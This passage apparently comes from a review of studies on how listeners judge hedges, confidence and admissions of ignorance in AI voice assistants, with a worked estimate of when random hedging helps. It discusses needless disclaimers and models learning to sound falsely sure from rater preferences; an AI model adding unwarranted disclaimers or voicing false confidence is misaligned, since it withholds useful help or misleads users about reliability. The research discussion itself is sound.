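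*Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025) had 40 Chinese listeners rate statements by human speakers and AI copies of their voices. Voices that sounded more confident got better ratings, and the increase was larger for the AI voices. But the analysis measured confidence by the same listeners' ratings, so people who liked a voice may have rated it highly on everything.

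However, hesitation can protect a voice's reputation in some settings. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people took turns with a synthetic voice at naming and finding pictures on a grid. The voice either spoke fluently or said "uh" or "um" before naming a picture. Ratings of the fluent voice's competence and dependability fell during the task, while those of the hesitant voice stayed about the same. But the analysis included only 56 people, and naming pictures doesn't require expertise, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge a hesitant answer about medicine.

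### Admitting ignorance of the unknowable

People reward an assistant for admitting ignorance when nobody could know the answer. In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn’t know?*, Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues (2025) asked 124 children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents to choose the better speaker from pairs of simulated smart speakers. For each question, one speaker gave an exact answer and the other said it did not know because nobody could answer precisely.

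Some questions had no knowable answer, such as how many leaves there are on all the world's trees. One speaker answered over 809 trillion, while the other admitted ignorance. Adults and older children tended to prefer the speaker that admitted ignorance. Most children preferred it from about age 8 for questions about the future, such as the most popular boys' name in three years, but only from about age 10 for impossible counts. Older children familiar with voice assistants were more willing to accept an exact answer to an impossible question.

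On questions with knowable answers, such as the number of keys on a piano, children chose the speaker that claimed not to know less than 25% of the time. This is the closest thing to a test of how people judge performed humility in a smart speaker. However, that speaker also wrongly claimed that the question had no precise answer, and it never gave one. The children might have chosen the speaker more often if it had said, "I'm no expert, but there are 88."

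### Too much doubt, or too little attention

Listeners lose good answers when they heed uninformative disclaimers. In the 100-question example, a listener who discards the 40 answers disclaimed by the assistant with uninformative disclaimers loses 36 good answers to avoid 4 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. A wrong drug dose might do that much harm, but bad advice about dough is unlikely to.

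Checking an answer costs less than discarding it, though it takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 23 seconds longer on answers with the impersonal hedge than on unhedged ones. They were also less likely to end up with the right answer when the system had been right:

| Hedge | Participant right when the system was right: unhedged | Hedged | Participant right when the system was wrong: unhedged | Hedged |
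|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of when random hedging helps. The first-person hedge cost people 3.0 percentage points when the system was right and gained them 8.4 when it was wrong. If the system is right with probability *p*, the average change in people's accuracy is

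8.4 × (1 − *p*) − 3.0 × *p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below about 0.74. With a system that is right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would cost people about 2 points of accuracy, and impersonal ones about 9. Kim and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory, and people might respond differently to a more reliable system. But the benefit of random doubt in their experiment clearly depended on how often the system was wrong.

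Listeners can avoid these losses by learning to ignore the disclaimers, but then they may miss a useful one. Suppose the developer improves the assistant so that it disclaims only 12 answers, 9 of them wrong. A listener who has stopped paying attention to disclaimers will accept all 9 wrong answers.

None of these experiments followed people for long enough to see whether constant doubt has this effect. The nearest evidence comes from Rathi and colleagues, who found that bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedges are common, than in English. The participants seem to have allowed for the way people normally talk in each language. But they brought that habit to the experiment, so the result doesn't show how quickly someone would learn to ignore a particular assistant's hedges.

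The same participants also relied more on emphatic answers in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues combined these reliance rates with GPT-4o's error rate when it sounded emphatic. They estimated that people would rely on a wrong answer in about 12% of its emphatic Japanese replies, compared with 7% of its emphatic English ones, even though the model hedged more in Japanese.

### What raters would teach a model

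Most of this evidence suggests that preference training would discourage needless doubt. People were less willing to use a system that said "I'm not sure", confident voices got better ratings, and children preferred a smart speaker that answered answerable questions. This fits DeVilling's argument that raters teach models to sound sure. If that is right, needless disclaimers must usually have another source, such as imitation of human writing, abstention training or rules about professional advice.

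The pressure may vary between replies. Raters would probably reward "I don't know" when a question obviously has no answer. They would have less reason to penalise an impersonal hedge, since such hedges did not make people less willing to use Kim and colleagues' system. A rater who can see that an answer is wrong may prefer a hedged version of it, while one who can't check may choose the reply that sounds surer. Companies can also instruct raters to reward accuracy over manner, so ordinary users' reactions are an imperfect guide to what raters choose.

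Listeners may also prefer a conversation overall without liking the hedges in it. In OpenAI's conversation tests of GPT-Live, a voice could have won because it was warm or quick to respond, even if its disclaimers annoyed the people listening.

A common model of preferences shows how this could teach modesty by accident. It gives each reply a score and puts the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at

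1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b*))),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Suppose warmth adds 0.8 to a reply's score and a needless disclaimer subtracts 0.3. A warm reply with a disclaimer then beats a cold reply without one about 62% of the time. If most of the warm replies in the training data also contain disclaimers, the model that learns to predict raters' choices may give the disclaimer some of the credit for the warmth. To learn that people dislike the disclaimer, it needs comparisons between equally warm replies with and without one.

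Researchers could run the same comparison with listeners by playing one recorded answer with and without "I'm no expert, but", keeping the voice and timing the same. They could ask people which version they prefer, how accurate they think it is, and whether they would act on it. They could also repeat this over several weeks, with disclaimers that predict errors for some people and are random for others, to test whether listeners learn to tell useful doubt from a habit of speech.
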